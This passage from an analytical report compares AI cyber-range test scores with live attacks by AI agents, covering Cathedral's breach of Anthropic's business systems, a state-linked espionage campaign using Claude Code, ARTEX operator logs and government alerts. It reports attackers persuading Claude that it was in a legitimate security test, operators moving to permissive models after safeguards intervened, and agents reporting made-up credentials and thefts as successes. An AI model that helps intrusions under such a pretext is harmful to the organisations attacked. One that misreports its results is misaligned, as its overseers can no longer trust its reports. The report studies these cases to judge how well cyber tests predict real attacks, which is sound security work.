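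A count of valid reports also leaves out the companies where the agent found nothing. Suppose one agent tries 5,000 companies and finds a weakness at 2% of them, while another tries 500 and finds one at 10%. The first succeeds at 100 companies and the second at 50. A leaderboard of valid reports would rank the first agent higher, although the second is five times as likely to succeed against a given company.

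Anthropic's bounty programme produced a much-discussed case in October 2026. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral entered the company through third-party software. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, adds that the agents found paths into sales, personnel and IT systems.

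Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the breach means, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Washington Post. Cathedral reached meeting records, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Cathedral argued in a draft report that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the most advanced organisations.

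Anthropic confirmed the access but accused Cathedral of exaggerating its importance for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft for the Post, thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

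Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The 12-hour figure leaves out these attempts. If they took three days of continuous work, the whole attack took 84 hours. The agents' success also depended on a change of route, and 凤凰网 does not make clear whether a person or an agent chose it. Cathedral sells AI security tools and picked its target to draw attention to security at leading AI companies, so it had reasons to publicise a success.

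Still, the case included a working security team, which most cyber ranges lack. According to Anthropic, its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. Detection within a day would stop many longer attacks, but these agents had already reached internal data before they lost access.

AISI's Zero Energy range had no cloud systems or suppliers, so an agent could not have taken Cathedral's route there. A company could do well against every agent on such a range and still be vulnerable to an attack through its sales software.

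### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach*, the group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

This report is more informative than most reports of attacks because it gives an approximate number of targets. If "a small number" means three, the success rate was 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 27%. But the group presumably chose organisations for the secrets they held, so the rate might not apply to other companies. It is also unclear how often the group tried each target, or how many it considered and dropped before starting.

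PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* reports that the attackers convinced Claude it was taking part in a legitimate security test. Claude then mapped systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and stole login details. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in occasionally, often just to tell it to continue.

We can't infer from that share how well Claude would have done alone. If people make 15 of an attack's 100 decisions, those 15 may include which target to choose, how to recover from a dead end and whether a stolen file is valuable. On a cyber range, the designers have already chosen the target, and the agent has to recover from dead ends by itself.

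Claude also reported successes that had not happened. According to the accountants' institute ICAEW, Claude made up usernames and passwords and presented publicly available information as secret. Outsiders cannot check how often this occurred. The Express Tribune reported that Anthropic had not released the technical data needed to confirm its findings, and that the names of the breached organisations and the amount of stolen data remained unknown.

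The nearest test result suggested that AI offered attackers little help. RAND gave people hard CTF tasks and up to eight hours to solve them with the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder tasks. But a month later, Anthropic detected a campaign in which AI was doing most of the work.

The two results involved different users and tools. RAND's participants ranged from novices to people with some security training, and they had to carry out a chatbot's suggestions themselves. The espionage group had experience and used an agent that could run commands. When RAND later gave the same tasks to Claude Code with newer models, the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Both the model and the tools had changed, so the improvement does not show how much the tools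 alone contributed. But RAND's first test measured what people could do with chatbots and was a poor guide to what skilled attackers could do with agents.

### A look inside attackers' records

Criminals rarely publish their failures, but some have left records of them exposed. Attackers began using ARTEX, an open-source control program for security testing with AI agents, soon after its release in July 2026. The security company Check Point studied such attacks from the operators' side in *Inside ARTEX* (2026). Its researchers found ten badly configured installations with publicly readable databases, which contained the operators' instructions and the agents' actions.

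Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, describes a campaign against cryptocurrency services in which the operators set 292 objectives and then gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, or almost 1,400 per objective, and recorded 230 findings. The campaign earned nothing. In some cases, an agent mistook a normal reply from a service for proof that it had stolen cryptocurrency.

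A tester could score this campaign in very different ways. Dividing 230 findings by 292 objectives gives 79%, but a single objective can produce several findings, and some findings may be trivial or false. If the goal was to steal money, the success rate was zero. These two scores resemble milestone and end-to-end scores on a cyber range, except that no checking program had confirmed the campaign's findings.

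Across the ten installations, the agents exploited serious flaws, exposed databases and obtained cloud login details. One agent identified and carried out a supply-chain attack without further direction. The operators mostly looked for easy targets rather than pursuing one chosen organisation, so their agents could move on when one proved difficult. The sample may also over-represent careless operators, since careful ones did not leave their own databases open.

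Models from DeepSeek's Flash family were the most common in these installations. On AISI's The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. That result correctly suggests that cheap models struggle to complete a long attack. But such models could still damage poorly protected targets, so the result does not show that they pose little danger.

ARTEMIS, Claude in the espionage campaign and the agents in ARTEX all claimed successes they had not achieved. An agent that wrongly believes it has stolen money, for example, may stop too early. Most tests reveal little about how much these false claims matter, because a program checks the flag or the machine's state to decide whether the agent succeeded. Testers could withhold the feedback that agents got on AISI's ranges, ask the agent to report what it achieved, and publish the share of false claims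 beside the success rate.

### The rise in reported attacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks that use programs such as ARTEX. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks across several sectors since September. None of the exploited weaknesses were new, and standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. Attackers had gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost.

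The US cyber agency CISA described a similar pattern in an alert six days later. According to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026), the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. The alert gives no details of individual incidents, and Martin's account of the British findings gives no counts. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot calculate a success rate for any agent.

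AI-assisted attacks can also increase without a rise in attacks overall. If criminals make 1,000 attacks a month and the share that uses AI agents grows from 5% to 20%, AI-assisted attacks quadruple but the total stays the same. This might explain why experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses when *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) was published on 3 November. Another explanation is that evidence of the autumn attacks arrived late.

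Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) points out that security records often contain no sign that an attacker used AI, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any company can prove. ARTEX leaves recognisable traces, so when many attackers adopt it, investigators may identify a larger share of these attacks than before. Part of the apparent rise would then come from better recognition.

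Installation counts have similar limits, because an installed control panel is not a successful attack. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX by early November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers had found 8,427 exposed panels by December. The tool is spreading, but some of these panels may belong to security teams that use ARTEX for its original purpose.

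Skilled people are also involved in some of the attacks. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six hacking groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, that used the tool to speed up work they were already doing. Their results come from people and agents working together, while a cyber range usually tests the agent alone.

The rise did not depend on the models with the best test scores. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes campaigns that combined ARTEX with mid-range downloadable models and familiar techniques. In late September and early October, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches. Reports describe attackers changing identifiers in requests to retrieve other people's records, a kind of attack that a web snapshot cannot test.

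Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in April, but the rise in attacks came only after ARTEX made cheap models easier to use in them. Other causes may have contributed to this single episode, but it suggests that a forecast of the number of attacks should account for the price of weaker models, the quality of free control programs and the strength of safeguards, as well as the best model's score on a range. Gibson reports that one operator moved to more permissive Chinese models after Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards intervened.

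One forecast based on test results has proved fairly accurate. In June 2026, after its agents had solved every CTF task, RAND wrote that unskilled novices could probably exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they could not already. By November, agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses on a large scale. The part of the forecast about novices is harder to confirm, because the groups Microsoft named are not novices and the skill of most other operators is unknown.

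These agents also behave much as agents do on undefended ranges. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, reports that attackers who use such programs give up stealth for speed, and the NCSC found their activity noisy and easy to detect. A range that does not penalise alerts may therefore reasonably model attacks on companies that do not monitor their networks. But defenders are more likely to notice noisy attacks, so quieter agents could be missing from these reports.

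Agents have also broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the intrusion at Hugging Face as the most severe case the company has identified of its models doing this.

### How many results can be paired

The table sets each live result beside the closest test result. "Understated" means that the agent achieved more than someone relying on the test would have expected. Only the first three rows use the same model and control program in both columns.

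| Live result | Nearest test result | How the test did |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 outscored five of ten professionals | 48.6% on Cybench, barely ahead of CyAgent | Understated its lead over CyAgent |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 came last of the agents that took part | 45.9% on Cybench, close to ARTEMIS | Overstated |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 came second to last | 35% on Cybench, the lowest of the three | Roughly right |
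| ARTEMIS with mixed models came second overall | 35% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4 with CyAgent | Understated |
| Claude and its operators entered a few of about 30 espionage targets | Chatbots of similar age barely helped RAND's participants | Understated, but users and tools differed |
| Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems | Zero Energy, which has no cloud systems or suppliers | Not comparable |
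| Agents in ARTEX, often with DeepSeek Flash models, broke into weak targets | DeepSeek V4-Pro's low score on The Last Ones | Understated the danger to weak targets |

Tests understated agents' performance against live systems more often than they overstated it, but selective reporting alone could produce that pattern. Successful intrusions make the news, but if a model with an excellent range score failed against 50 companies, probably nobody would publish the result. Only the university study reported its weak agents along with its strong ones, and it also contains the one clear case of a test overstating live performance.

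The three exact pairs are too few to establish a statistical relationship. The correlation between their Cybench scores and live scores is 0.56, but with three pairs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 62% of the time. The pairs are also not fully independent, since two use GPT-5, two use CyAgent and all three come from the same network. They therefore provide only one case for judging whether Cybench predicts success on networks in general.

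A useful study could be fairly small. If the true correlation between test and live results were 0.7, about 14 independent pairs of results would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.5 would require about 29 pairs. The agents should differ in both model and control program, and should attack several networks.

Lin and colleagues plan to build runnable copies of live environments, which would allow a closer comparison. The university has fixed the weaknesses the participants found, so nobody can repeat the original test on the real network. A copy could preserve the network as it was in 2025, and researchers could then run the original agents on it and compare their scores with those from the live network.
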